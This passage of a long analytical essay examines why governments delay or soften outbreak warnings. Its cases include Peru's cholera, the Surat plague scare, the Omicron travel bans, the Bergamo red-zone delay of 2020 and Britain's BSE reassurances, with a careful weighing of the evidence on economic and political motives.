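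The drop in reports could also reflect better health, if the Saudi rule led more people to get vaccinated, but reporting should then have fallen in the worst-affected countries too. Laxminarayan and colleagues also point out that the vaccine scheme came with a standard method of reporting, which probably accounts for some of the later rise. However, they would expect this method to help most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it.

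The evidence that reporting fell after the Saudi rule is weaker than the evidence that it rose under the vaccine scheme. With measles as a baseline, the fall shrank to 3.4 points a year and was only marginally significant, while the rise held at 6.6. Both policies also followed large epidemics, and meningitis epidemics in the region recur every 5 to 12 years, so some of the fall and rise may reflect that cycle. Laxminarayan and colleagues acknowledge that a study of this type cannot prove causation. Still, the data fit the idea that rewards encourage reporting at least as well as the idea that penalties suppress it.

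Unlike these studies, *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the people who do the reporting. It asked 56 field epidemiologists (specialists who investigate outbreaks on site) working in 19 countries and territories to rate how strongly each possible barrier affected reporting.

| Barrier to reporting | High impact | Some impact | No impact |
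|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough staff | 50.0% | 32.1% | 12.5% |
| Too few resources to detect outbreaks | 48.2% | 39.3% | 10.7% |
| Fear of punishment or blame | 42.9% | 33.9% | 19.6% |
| Fear of media exposure | 41.1% | 42.9% | 12.5% |
| Pressure not to report | 39.3% | 30.4% | 23.2% |
| Fear of economic damage | 35.7% | 42.9% | 17.9% |

Lack of staff ranked first and economic fear well down the list, but they were only eight respondents apart, too small a gap to rank the barriers by. Most respondents had probably seen shortages and fear combine as barriers. Most respondents in lower-middle- and upper-middle-income countries thought economic fear had at least some effect, while most of the few in high-income countries thought it had none.

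In the interviews, one epidemiologist recalled investigating cholera in a town that did not want to declare an outbreak because it depended on tourism. Another described a province that blocked a hospital's report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, apparently because a new disease would get the head of the provincial hospital into trouble. Talwar and colleagues also heard that some national governments notify WHO only once their own response is under way, although the rules require notification within 24 hours. They suspect that these governments want to be able to say an outbreak is under control when they announce it.

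The respondents were volunteers describing other people's motives. Only 14 of the 27 training programmes and networks that the researchers contacted passed on the invitation, to a pool of graduates and trainees that probably numbers in the thousands. Three-quarters of the respondents worked in lower-middle-income countries, and people who care about suppressed reports may well have been more likely to respond. Still, an epidemiologist who has watched a superior block a report knows something that isn't recorded in any dataset of report dates.

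### What happened to countries that spoke up

*Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) describes the two cases that officials usually have in mind when they expect disclosing an outbreak to cause economic losses.

Peru identified cholera north of Lima in late January 1991. Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned its perishable food, Argentina banned its fish and suspended a football match, and within two weeks the European Community was boycotting all Peruvian fish. WHO and the CDC pointed out that nobody had ever documented a cholera outbreak caused by commercially imported food, but this made little difference. Cash and Narasimhan cite estimates of more than $770 million in lost trade for 1991 and $150 million in lost tourism. Another widely quoted figure for lost food sales and tourism combined is $790 million.

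These sums do not measure what Peru lost by being honest, though they are often treated that way, because it could hardly have kept the epidemic secret. By 9 February hospitals had admitted 1,859 people with cholera, and the disease soon spread to neighbouring countries, eventually causing more than a million cases in the region. Importers would have found out within weeks whatever the ministry said. A fair measure would compare the bans Peru suffered with those it would have suffered after being caught hiding cholera, and nobody has estimated that difference.

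India's experience in 1994 better supports the fear of economic loss. On 20 September a hospital in Surat admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonia, and two died within a day. Bacteria in the patients' sputum resembled plague bacteria. Officials declared an outbreak at once instead of waiting about a week for laboratory confirmation. As many as 500,000 people fled the area. Several countries stopped flights, Bangladesh stopped goods and people at the border, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods, though WHO had asked for no restrictions. Most estimates of the total loss exceed $2 billion.

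A WHO team later found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat but none of plague spreading between people in India's major cities. An Indian institute reported that no case met WHO's bacteriological standard. So officials who acted before they were certain set off a vast reaction to what was at most a small outbreak. A health minister elsewhere who studied the episode could reasonably conclude that it is better to wait for laboratory confirmation. That lesson is dangerous because a week's delay in a real plague epidemic could do great harm.

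But reporting doesn't always lead to punishment. Peru and Vietnam each reported more confirmed plague cases than India in 1993 and 1994, and no country restricted trade or travel with either because of it. The United States had 14 confirmed cases and two deaths in 1994. Cash and Narasimhan blame much of this difference in treatment on television pictures of masked crowds leaving Surat. They chose to study Peru and India because things went badly there, and officials remember those countries for the same reason. WHO monitors some 800 outbreaks a year, most of which never make international headlines. Reporting an ordinary outbreak may cost a country almost nothing, but an official with a strange new cluster of deaths can't know whether it will turn out to be ordinary.

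The travel bans of November 2021 are harder to dismiss as evidence that the fear is justified. South African scientists had identified a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November. Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours the next day, before WHO had named the variant, and the United States and the European Union soon restricted travel from the region as well. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken before the bans began. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other governments were punishing the country for being good at genetic sequencing. The complaint had some merit, because places that had the variant but weaker surveillance at first escaped the bans. South Africa's report was enough to bring on the bans without a new emergency declaration, as the one for COVID-19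 had been in force since January 2020.

Wealth gives a country limited protection from economic loss during an outbreak. During the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, Worsnop notes, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice, and the United States, which had one of the highest case counts, was the main target of pork bans. But a large economy can absorb the loss of some pork exports far more easily than Peru could the loss of its fish trade.

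### How much damage does the alarm itself do?

Travellers cancel trips and shoppers stay at home when they are afraid of a disease, whether or not an official has told them to. An official who blames all of the lost business on the alarm will overestimate how much business a delay would save. To separate the effect of fear from the effect of official orders, researchers need to compare places that faced the same danger under different orders.

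*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used mobile phone records of visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries in the United States. It compared businesses within the same commuting zone, the area in which people live and work, but on opposite sides of a county or state border where the rules differed. Customers on both sides read the same news and faced about the same risk of COVID-19 infection, so a gap in visits can reasonably be attributed to the rules. Overall, visits fell by 60 percentage points. Legal restrictions accounted for about 7 of those points, and most of the rest seems to have come from people choosing to avoid infection. Visits began to drop before the orders took effect, and they dropped further where more people had died.

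The pattern persisted in a later update from the Becker Friedman Institute, the University of Chicago centre that published the work. In that update, the spring stay-at-home orders reduced consumer activity by 7.7%, and the estimated policy effect in a later period was similar, at 8.9%. Local deaths reduced activity in both later periods the update covers.

These results concern orders to close or stay at home and shouldn't be applied directly to alarms. Americans already knew about the virus when the orders came. A national declaration of emergency reaches people on both sides of a county line at once, so any fear it causes cancels out of the comparison and is counted in the larger share that Goolsbee and Syverson attribute to private choice. Their evidence undermines the claim that restrictions wrecked the economy, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when an official is the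 first to warn people of danger.

The evidence from the 1918 influenza is older and more disputed. An early version of a study by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner compared 43 American cities and found that those which closed schools, theatres and churches sooner and for longer did no worse economically afterwards and, if anything, did better. Lilley, Lilley and Rinaldi (2020), in *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth*, objected that the cities with the strictest measures had been growing faster before the pandemic. Many were in the West, which was booming and had more warning because the influenza travelled from east to west. Once they allowed for earlier growth, they found an effect they called a "noisy zero".

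Correia, Luck and Verner (2020), in *Response to Lilley, Lilley, and Rinaldi (2020)*, replied that part of the criticism relied on inaccurate population figures. Lilley and colleagues had used figures for 1917 that were projected from growth between 1900 and 1910, and some were very inaccurate. Spokane's was more than 50% above the census counts of both 1910 and 1920. The average error was 6.7%, about ten times the share of Americans killed by the influenza. But Correia and colleagues conceded that, in factory data going back to 1899, the stricter cities were growing faster well before the pandemic. Adjusting for population in 1900 removed much of that difference. They had no annual factory data between 1914 and 1919, the years that mattered most, and they called their evidence "indicative, not conclusive".

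The argument was mostly about whether closures had helped the economy. Neither side found that they had hurt it, so even the critics' findings give little support to the fear that precaution ruins cities. However, the estimates were noisy and could have missed a moderate loss as easily as a moderate gain. The measures of 1918 were also milder than those of 2020 and were used against a much deadlier disease, so they probably did more good relative to their economic cost.

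On this evidence, officials have more reason to fear how foreign governments will react than how a warning will affect shoppers at home. Shoppers respond mainly to the danger, which they will eventually find out about anyway. A foreign government under pressure to be seen to act may respond to the announcement itself, as many seem to have done in August 2014, and it has little to lose by imposing a ban.

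Averages also hide which businesses lose. Goolsbee and Syverson found that the orders of 2020 shifted a good deal of spending from "nonessential" businesses to "essential" ones, such as from restaurants to grocers, but had little effect on the total. Restaurant owners who lose business will complain to the mayor, while grocers are unlikely to lobby for a lockdown. Business pressure doesn't always favour delay, however. In October 1918, representatives of the US Shipping Board urged San Francisco to close its places of amusement because influenza had already held up shipbuilding in the East and they wanted to avoid the same delays in the western yards.

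## Did business pressure delay the closure of Alzano and Nembro in 2020?

In February 2020, employers in the Italian province of Bergamo took the opposite side from the Shipping Board and campaigned to keep working as the coronavirus spread through the Val Seriana, an industrial valley near the city of Bergamo. Alzano Lombardo and Nembro, two towns at the lower end of the valley, together had about 25,000 inhabitants and a fast-growing outbreak. The government's scientific advisers recommended closing off the towns, but no one did. Critics blame the employers, while the politicians involved have mostly blamed each other.

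Italy declared a state of emergency promptly but was late to take protective action. The cabinet made the declaration on 31 January, the day after WHO declared an international emergency and three weeks before doctors found the virus spreading in Lombardy.

### From Codogno to the closure of Lombardy

On 21 February doctors identified Italy's "patient one" at the hospital in Codogno, in Lombardy's Lodi province. The health minister, Roberto Speranza, and the president of Lombardy, Attilio Fontana, ordered the area closed the same day. Il Post's *Cosa è andato storto in Val Seriana* (2020) recounts that police and soldiers surrounded Codogno and its neighbours at dawn on 23 February. People could not enter or leave, and schools and most workplaces shut. Italians came to call this kind of quarantine a "red zone".

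That same Sunday, the hospital in Alzano confirmed its first two cases. Managers closed it and reopened it a few hours later. Prosecutors later alleged that the managers had no reason to reopen it and had not disinfected the building, according to AGI's *Inchiesta Covid Conte Speranza e Fontana indagati a Bergamo* (2023). The local health authority's reports, which Blitz Quotidiano summarised, describe about two hours of cleaning in the emergency department. Either way, infected patients had been on the wards since 4 February, according to the prosecutors' scientific consultant, the microbiologist Andrea Crisanti (Espansione TV, 2023).

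The best account of the following days is a court order by the panel for ministerial crimes at the Tribunale di Brescia (2023). The government's scientific committee met daily from 26 February to 1 March and did not think that conditions in the Val Seriana justified another red zone. On 27 February Fontana's office sent the health ministry proposals that largely kept Lombardy's existing measures for another week. The next day it sent figures showing that the epidemic was not easing, but it did not single out the valley.

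The committee changed its mind on 2 March and told the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, that the two towns needed limits on entry and exit. Conte asked for more time to reflect, according to *Covid-19* (Chiappani, 2025). In its minutes of 3 March, quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, the committee recorded more than 20 cases in each town and recommended the measures already in force around Codogno. Lombardy's health councillor, Giulio Gallera, supported the idea that day. Two days later 250 police officers arrived in the province, ready to seal the towns, but they never received the order. On 8 March the government instead restricted movement across all of Lombardy.

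The delay was 14 days counting from the first cases at Alzano, or 10 counting from 27 February, as prosecutors preferred. But the committee was still advising against closure on 27 February, and its doubts look genuine. On 24 February it had found the data too poor to describe the epidemic properly, and in a circular on 27 February the health ministry still treated the infectiousness of the virus as partly unknown. According to Domani, neither the government nor the region asked for a red zone in the valley in late February. The six days after 2 March are harder to excuse, because the experts had given clear advice by then.

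### What the employers wanted

On 28 February, Confindustria Bergamo, the local branch of Italy's main employers' federation, released a video for foreign customers called "Bergamo is running". In an accompanying notice, it told them that the risk of infection was low, that heavy screening made Italy's infection rate look misleadingly high, and that member companies were "running their own businesses, as usual". It was trying to prevent what amounted to pre-emptive sanctions by foreign buyers. The same day, Marco Bonometti, who led Confindustria's Lombardy branch, told the press that the public should understand that life was returning to normal. He later acknowledged that employers had opposed sealing off the area.

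Local businesses had a good deal to lose from a closure. The journalist Francesca Nava, quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, calculated that a red zone around the two towns would have stopped 376 companies with almost 4,000 workers and a yearly turnover of €700 million. A closure of about two weeks, like Codogno's, would have interrupted roughly €27 million of business, some of which the companies could have made up later. That is small compared with the cost of shutting down a region of 10 million people, but a few hundred owners would have borne most of the loss and knew they would.

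Some mayors, like employers, wanted to carry on. Chiappani recalls mayors encouraging residents to go out for an aperitif under the slogan "Bergamo is not afraid", and Milan's mayor shared a video with the message that Milan doesn't stop. Politicians who depended on local votes evidently thought reassurance was popular, whether or not factory owners lobbied them.

This proves that employers openly opposed closure, but not that they changed anyone's decision. The video came out when the scientific committee also opposed a red zone, and the video's claim about low risk repeated official health advice. A local paper, Valseriana News' *E se fosse stata dichiarata zona rossa* (2021), accuses the decision-makers of letting business take them hostage. Useful evidence for that accusation would be an email, a call or a witness linking an employer to the hesitation between 2 and 8 March. Prosecutors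 collected officials' emails and chat messages, yet the charges in the Brescia order do not mention employers. This is only weak evidence in the employers' favour, because the charges were of negligence and prosecutors did not need to prove a motive.

The form of the eventual closure is more suggestive of business pressure. The decree of 8 March covered vastly more people than a local red zone would have, but it let them travel to work, and most factories stayed open until the government halted non-essential production about two weeks later. This hurt industry less than a red zone would have. However, the virus had spread across Lombardy by then, so a government that employers had not lobbied might also have thought a two-town zone pointless.

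### Who had the power to close the towns?

Fontana defended himself by saying the decision belonged to Rome. According to Blitz Quotidiano, Giorgio Gori, then mayor of Bergamo, recalled Fontana telling the mayors of Lombardy's main cities that he had no power to create a red zone in the valley. Gori also thought the national government had hesitated between 3 and 8 March.

The law was unclear. A decree of 23 February required the "competent authorities" to take adequate and proportionate containment measures in any town with a case that nobody could trace. But it didn't require a red zone or any other particular measure, and it was vague about which authority had to act. The prime minister was to adopt measures after consulting the ministers and regional presidents concerned. Until he did so, local authorities could act in cases of extreme necessity and urgency.

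The Brescia judges read this to mean that a regional president was responsible when such cases were confined to one region, and the prime minister otherwise. By late February several regions had them, so the judges assigned the decision to Conte. Antonio Chiappani, Bergamo's chief prosecutor when the office there ended its investigation, thinks their premise was wrong. Both towns, after all, are well inside Lombardy. If the judges and a chief prosecutor can disagree about this years later, a regional president might have been honestly unsure during the epidemic.

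But legal uncertainty explains less of the delay than it seems to. Speranza and Fontana closed Codogno together within a day, two days before the decree existed and without first consulting the scientific committee. They could have done the same for Alzano. In his messages of 27 and 28 February, as the judges describe them, Fontana proposed keeping roughly the measures Lombardy had and did not ask for permission or legal advice. Gori pointed out that Emilia-Romagna, Lazio, Campania and Calabria all created their own red zones, though they did so in mid-March, when the whole country was already under restrictions and closing one more town was politically much easier.

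The argument is weaker still for the national government. It had sent 250 officers to the province by 5 March, which it probably would not have done if it believed it had no power to use them. Conte told a parliamentary inquiry in August 2026 that his government never considered overriding the regions during the pandemic. Il Foglio's *Conte's hearing before the Covid Committee* (2026) called this "a conscious political choice, not merely a practical one". Conte was describing his general policy, but if he chose not to use the power, he presumably knew he had it.

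Most plausibly, unclear authority contributed to the inaction of late February and afterwards served mainly as an excuse. Each side could blame the other, which fits what Hood calls agency strategies for shifting responsibility, and neither had to plan it. This explanation does not establish what Conte was reflecting on after 2 March.

Il Giornale's *La domanda che imbarazza l'ex premier* (2026) reported that Conte had refused the red zone for "economic reasons", citing a document held by the parliamentary inquiry. If the document is authentic and dates from those days, it would be the best evidence of motive in the case. But the newspaper is hostile to Conte, and its claim that Lombardy was asking for the closure fits only the period from 3 March, since the region had not asked in February.

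Even if economic concerns were shown to have delayed the closure, that would not prove business pressure, because a prime minister can worry about jobs and national income without being lobbied. The Brescia judges considered such worries legitimate. They listed the rights that a red zone restricts, including the rights to work, travel and run a business, and wrote that nobody should impose one without weighing the evidence and the consequences.

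### How many deaths would an earlier closure have prevented?

Crisanti estimated for the prosecutors that a red zone from 27 February would have prevented 4,148 excess deaths in Bergamo province, or 67.5% of the total. That implies a total of about 6,100 deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Press accounts of Crisanti's report put the number prevented at 2,659 for a closure on 3 March. This second estimate is more relevant to the politicians' conduct because it covers only the period after the committee had changed its advice. The difference between the estimates implies an average of around 300 additional deaths for each day of delay between the two dates.

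Crisanti reached these numbers by projecting how the epidemic would have grown with a red zone in place and comparing the projection with the deaths that occurred. The report gave a 95% probability that the result was correct. Such a probability usually covers uncertainty within a model, but not the chance that the model's assumptions are wrong.

Only 55 of the 4,148 deaths were in Alzano and 108 in Nembro, less than 4% of the total, so nearly all the benefit depends on the assumption that the red zone would have kept the virus from reaching the rest of the province. Yet Crisanti said that about 100 people at Alzano's hospital were already infected when doctors found the Codogno case, as Blitz Quotidiano reported. By 27 February, visitors, staff and discharged patients had had three weeks to carry the virus elsewhere. Lombardy's data showed a similar situation in several other places, including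 the city of Bergamo. A closure would very probably have saved lives, but 4,148 looks more like a best case than a central estimate.

The Brescia judges dismissed the estimate as a "theoretical study" that could not link the lack of a red zone to any particular person's death. The prosecutors had named 57 victims. One had died on 22 February, at least ten others had fallen ill before 26 February, and one was a hospital employee who had given investigators a statement in May 2020 and was listed by mistake. These are good reasons to reject a manslaughter charge, but they have little bearing on whether closing the valley would have reduced the number of deaths, since a measure can save thousands of people without anyone being able to name them.

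Chiappani, the former prosecutor, concedes that the projection was not scientific proof but objects to calling it conjecture, because it used the health ministry's own data. He points to Codogno and Vo' Euganeo in the Veneto region, where early closures contained the outbreaks. The comparison is useful, but two successes can't show what would have happened in a valley with a larger, older outbreak. Chiappani is also defending his own office's case. VareseNews (2023) noted that Crisanti's neutrality had come into question too, because by 2023 he was a senator for the Democratic Party. But that party had governed alongside Conte in 2020, so loyalty to it would hardly explain a report that damaged him.

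### What the courts and parliament have decided

L'Unione Sarda's *Covid, the investigation into Conte and Speranza has been closed* (2023) reported that the court in Brescia dismissed the cases against Conte and Speranza on 7 June 2023. On 24 July the court dismissed the related charges against Fontana, Gallera and 11 others, as Brescia's prosecutors had requested. Its main ground was that the crime of causing an epidemic applies to people who actively spread germs, not to people who fail to stop them. A judge in Bergamo closed the last part of the investigation, about Alzano's hospital, in late 2024, according to Espansione TV (2024).

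In 2025 the Joint Sections of Italy's highest criminal court, which settle disagreements between its judges, took a different view of the law. They ruled, in a case about protective equipment for hospital staff, that a person can commit the crime by omission. The ruling agreed with the Bergamo prosecutors on the legal point but did not revive their case, which the Brescia judges had also rejected for lack of proof that the omissions caused the deaths. None of these rulings decided why the government waited.

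Parliament set up an inquiry in 2024 with the same investigative powers as a court. Il Post's *Perché Conte è stato ascoltato dalla Commissione d'inchiesta sul Covid* (2026) reports that its chairman belongs to Fratelli d'Italia, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, and that the opposition parties voted against creating it. Conte called the inquiry a "firing squad" when he testified in August 2026. L'Eco di Bergamo's *Commissione Covid, Conte su Atalanta-Valencia* (2026) reports that at another hearing in November, he defended his government for letting a Champions League match go ahead on 19 February. He argued that the first Italian case came to light only after the match, so the government would have had to postpone it and a great many other gatherings before any Italian case was known. That defence is fair for 19 February, but it doesn't cover the days after 2 March, when he had the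 committee's advice.

The inquiry does not have to publish its report until the current legislature ends. The majority left the regions out of the inquiry's remit, and Conte complained that it did so to protect its own politicians in regional government, including Fontana. The omission makes it hard for the inquiry to establish whether Lombardy or Rome should have closed the two towns.

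## Why did British ministers keep saying that beef was safe?

In Bergamo, the employers who wanted to keep working were separate from the politicians who could have closed the towns. In Britain, a single department, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF), was responsible both for promoting farming and for protecting the public from dangerous food. MAFF was in charge when a new cattle disease appeared in 1986, and ministers kept assuring the public that beef was safe until March 1996.

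Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", fills the brain with tiny holes and is always fatal. It spread among cattle through feed containing the processed remains of other animals. People probably catch it by eating infected beef, and the human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), is also incurable. Both forms take years to cause symptoms, so infected cattle looked healthy, and in the 1980s no test could reliably identify them while they were alive.

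A new Labour government set up a public inquiry in January 1998 under a senior judge, Lord Phillips. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concluded that the previous, Conservative government "did not lie to the public about BSE". It found that ministers and officials had believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing "an alarmist over-reaction". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, drew on much of the same evidence but concluded that the government had covertly put sales of farm produce ahead of public health.

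### Twenty months inside the ministry

MAFF's scientists recognised BSE in November 1986. One of them later recalled that by December the ministry's veterinary laboratory had placed its staff under strict confidentiality. The inquiry found that MAFF restricted information about the disease in the first half of 1987, even within its own veterinary service.

The reasons appear in government records. When the chief veterinary officer first told his minister about BSE, he warned that publicity could lead to "hysterical demands for immediate, draconian Government measures" and that other countries might refuse British cattle. Officials also initially decided not to make the disease notifiable, which would have required people to report each case. One objected that doing so "might imply to the general public we know something they don't". The ministry therefore lacked an essential tool for tracking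 the epidemic, partly because officials worried about how using it would look.

By February 1988 the press was taking an interest, and senior officials changed their minds. Farmers were still selling visibly sick cattle for human food, and the officials advised the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, to have these animals slaughtered and to compensate the owners. They argued privately that people would otherwise blame the government if BSE turned out to infect humans, so here the wish to avoid blame favoured action. MacGregor refused. According to a minute by his private secretary, he couldn't see which savings would pay for it, and sugar beet growers had been using the same argument to claim compensation. He also thought slaughter would make "the export position much worse, not better".

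MAFF waited until March 1988 to tell the government's chief medical officer about BSE, and told him then because ministers needed his support for leaving sick cattle in the food supply. He insisted on a committee of outside experts instead. The committee, chaired by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, demanded at its first meeting on 20 June that sick cattle stop going into food. The same day, MAFF announced a ban on feeding the remains of cattle and sheep to cattle and sheep.

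The feed ban was the right measure, but it was incomplete. Pigs and poultry could still eat the suspect protein, although nobody knew whether they could catch the disease. MAFF had considered extending the ban to them but decided against it because they ate most of the animal protein that the rendering industry sold. Pig feed then contaminated cattle feed for about six years, which greatly prolonged the epidemic. Manufacturers also kept exporting the protein as meat and bone meal. Sales to the rest of the European Community doubled from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 in 1989, and Britain refused the European Commission's request to stop them.

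### From "remote" to "perfectly safe"

Southwood's committee reported in February 1989 that the risk to humans appeared remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. The committee relied largely on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, which was reassuring because there was no evidence that people had ever caught anything from eating sheep with scrapie. The comparison was reasonable but weak. MAFF suspected that BSE was scrapie that had spread to cattle, but could not be sure, and experiments published in 1987 indicated that once a strain of scrapie had jumped to a new species, nobody could predict which others it would infect.

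The committee had also adjusted its advice to what it thought the ministry would accept. It did not recommend keeping the brains of apparently healthy cattle out of food. Southwood said in 1996 that members had thought this "a no-goer", because MAFF already found their proposals "pretty revolutionary". Ministers cited the committee's advice as if it were purely scientific.

In November 1989 MAFF banned brains and certain other offal from human food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone point out that MAFF had learned that pet food and meat companies were about to remove the same material from their products, and ministers did not want industry to upstage them.

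In May 1990 scientists reported that a pet cat had died of a spongiform brain disease. Cats do not catch scrapie, so this was a sign that BSE could infect species that scrapie could not. That month, Agriculture Minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter, Cordelia, a beefburger in front of the cameras. The government's new advisory committee on these diseases also told policymakers in May that nobody could justify saying categorically that there was no risk to humans. On 7 June Gummer told the House of Commons that British beef was "perfectly safe" and that the scientific evidence for this was clear.

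The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* records that the government's usual line was that there was "no evidence that BSE can be transmitted to humans". That was literally true for years, but a shopper could easily take it to mean that scientists had looked hard and ruled it out. Gummer's version misstated the evidence. In late 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, went further and said that there was "no conceivable risk" from beef. BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reports that he called this statement a mistake in 2000. As with TEPCO's statements about its reactors, ministers sounded more confident as the evidence became more worrying.

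On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of CJD and that BSE was the probable cause.

### How reassurance caused further delay

Once ministers had called beef completely safe, every new precaution, even a cheap one, was awkward because it suggested that they had been wrong. Officials who have said nothing about a danger can take precautions without contradicting themselves.

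MAFF's minutes of a September 1989 meeting show that officials discussed mechanically recovered meat, which machines strip from carcasses and which often contained bits of nerve tissue. They recognised the possible danger, but saw that restricting the meat would make it hard to deny that other parts of the animal were dangerous too. The minutes record that "it was agreed not to raise it."

In February 1990 the environmental health officers who inspected slaughterhouses warned that workers were contaminating head meat when they removed the brain. The officers proposed removing the meat first, which would have cost very little. Gummer and his colleagues had qualms about removing the brain first and thought they should ban it, but their civil servants talked them out of it. One official wrote that new rules "would fuel debate on BSE generally" and lead to demands for action on spinal cords,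 with "grave consequences for the industry and for the export trade".

Officials also kept the advice reassuring. In 1990 the advisory committee's draft paper on the safety of beef stated that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee and that some offal still on sale had occasionally shown low levels of infection. After two departments had commented on the draft, the official who sent the final text to ministers told them that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" were gone. MAFF kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, the national body for tracking new diseases, out of BSE policy altogether. The chief medical officer for Wales recalled that involving it would have seemed like an admission that people might be at risk.

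The reassurance did the most damage in slaughterhouses. The offal ban worked only if workers removed every piece of spinal cord, which is tedious, and MAFF had said publicly that the ban was not scientifically necessary. In 1995 inspectors making unannounced visits found that 48% of abattoirs were breaking the rules. A representative of the enforcement staff said the official message had made the ban seem like "a bit of window dressing". The BSE Inquiry agreed that the government had not explained the possible risk to those who had to carry out the precautions, and that widespread disbelief in the danger had weakened enforcement. In a Commons debate, the Labour agriculture minister, Nick Brown, cited the inquiry's finding that a political desire for deregulation had also made enforcement laxer (Hansard, 2001).

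### Did they believe it?

Gummer's burger is fairly good evidence that he believed beef was safe. A minister might mislead strangers to protect farm incomes, but few would feed their own child something they thought could be fatal. The inquiry, as The Independent quotes it, found that many people who could see the risk objectively still felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen. The inquiry had good access to the evidence, including testimony from over 600 witnesses, and the government that appointed it might have welcomed harsh findings about its rivals.

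But believing that a risk is small doesn't justify saying that it is zero. In early 1988 a senior MAFF official told colleagues that there was no evidence that people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk". If ministers had been expressing honest uncertainty, they would have said the same in public. Instead they left out the doubt and expressed more confidence than their own advisers had, which needs explaining.

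The inquiry attributed the reassurances to fear of panic. It wrote that officials and ministers had followed an approach "whose object was sedation", and called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone attribute the reassurances mainly to concerns about commerce and public spending. The two explanations overlap considerably, because officials' main fear about panic was often that customers would stop buying beef.

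The main disagreement is over the inquiry's finding that MAFF had no policy of favouring agricultural producers at consumers' expense. For the period up to mid-1988, the documents count against this finding. The chief veterinary officer's warning and the minute of MacGregor's refusal to pay compensation were both written at the time, and the reasons they give do not put the safety of people eating beef first. However, the minute is weaker evidence of a bias towards farmers than it first appears, because the compensation would have gone to farmers with sick cows. MacGregor was protecting public money and the export trade, and only the export trade was a producers' interest. The decision on pig feed also helped renderers but hurt cattle farmers, whose herds went on catching the disease.

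The inquiry's account is stronger for the years after 1989. By then the main controls were in place, and ministers could sincerely think they had dealt with whatever risk there was. Most of the later documents show officials protecting an earlier statement, though the memo about head meat also mentions exports. None shows anyone who privately thought beef was killing people but said otherwise.

A ministry with two duties could produce this result without anyone deciding to sacrifice consumers. IRGC (2018), a case study by the International Risk Governance Council, concludes that the conflict between MAFF's duties probably encouraged it to take the most optimistic view of the danger. Southwood, who had watched the ministry closely, also described it in *'Too secret...too late'* as over-optimistic and inclined to take a "soft" line with industry, though he had some interest in blaming it for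 a judgement that his own committee had shared.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report that in other countries, governments that kept promotion and regulation in one institution, as Ireland did, were generally less cautious about BSE than those that separated them, as Austria did. But Ireland also had far more to lose, because it exports most of its beef, so the comparison can't show how much the institutions mattered. Britain later moved responsibility for food safety to a separate Food Standards Agency.

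### How long was the delay, and what did it cost?

Ministers hardly delayed in acknowledging that BSE was probably killing people. The first unusual cases of CJD came to light in 1995, and the inquiry judged that scientists had linked them to BSE as early as was reasonably possible. Farrar and Davis (2000), in *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, likewise attribute the long wait for Dorrell's announcement to the difficulty of the science.

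The delay was about eight years if the danger is defined as the possibility, which nobody could rule out, that BSE might infect people. Brown told the Commons that ministers knew of their officials' concerns from 24 February 1988. Southwood's published warning of 1989 partly acknowledged the danger, but ministers repeated only the reassuring part of it.

Nobody can say how many deaths the delay caused. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite an estimate that people ate 30,000 infected cattle, all at least halfway to showing symptoms, between the middle of 1988 and the end of 1989, when there was still no offal ban. The delay in introducing that ban may therefore have done more harm than anything Gummer said in 1990. Southwood doubted that anyone would ever know whether lax enforcement after 1989 had caused even one death.

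British deaths from vCJD stood at 137 when *The Contested Governance of European Food Safety* appeared in the mid-2000s, and the total has since levelled off at 178. In 1999, one scientist thought that between a hundred and a million more people might die. The risk to any one person eating beef did turn out to be remote, but ministers could not have known that when they called it remote.

By October 2000, according to The Telegraph, BSE had killed about 179,000 cattle, farmers and the government had destroyed another 4.4 million as a precaution, and taxpayers had paid more than £5 billion. The European Union banned British beef within days of Dorrell's announcement, ending exports worth £700 million a year. It allowed boneless beef under tight conditions from August 1999 and lifted the remaining restrictions in May 2006, a little over ten years after the ban began. MAFF's officials were right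 that other countries would react severely, but those countries were reacting to probable human deaths and to a government that had just reversed ten years of assurances. Nobody has calculated how much a franker statement in 1988 would have cost.

Ministers had good reason to avoid the most drastic remedy. Eradicating BSE at the start would have meant slaughtering almost the entire national herd, which van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate would have cost £12 billion to £15 billion. But most of the 1,200 or so visibly sick cattle recorded in 1987 and early 1988 went into human food, although compensating farmers for them would have cost about £1.5 million.

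## How did war keep the 1918 influenza out of public warnings?

British ministers talked up beef in peacetime, when newspapers could print what they liked, but the 1918 influenza struck countries at war. Their governments could punish editors, and most editors wanted to help the war effort anyway. A fairly mild wave in spring and summer was followed by a far deadlier one in the autumn. The pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people worldwide. The common claim that wartime governments hid the danger to protect morale is much too strong for Britain and the United States. *A year of terror and a century of reflection*, for instance, states that many news agencies could not write about the disease and reported "solely on morale boosting subjects".

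### Censors and willing editors

Censorship explains the disease's common name. Spain was neutral, and its newspapers reported the outbreak freely, including King Alfonso XIII's serious illness. Papers elsewhere copied these reports, so people called the disease "Spanish", though Stetler (2017) notes in *The 1918 Spanish Influenza* that there is no evidence it began in Spain.

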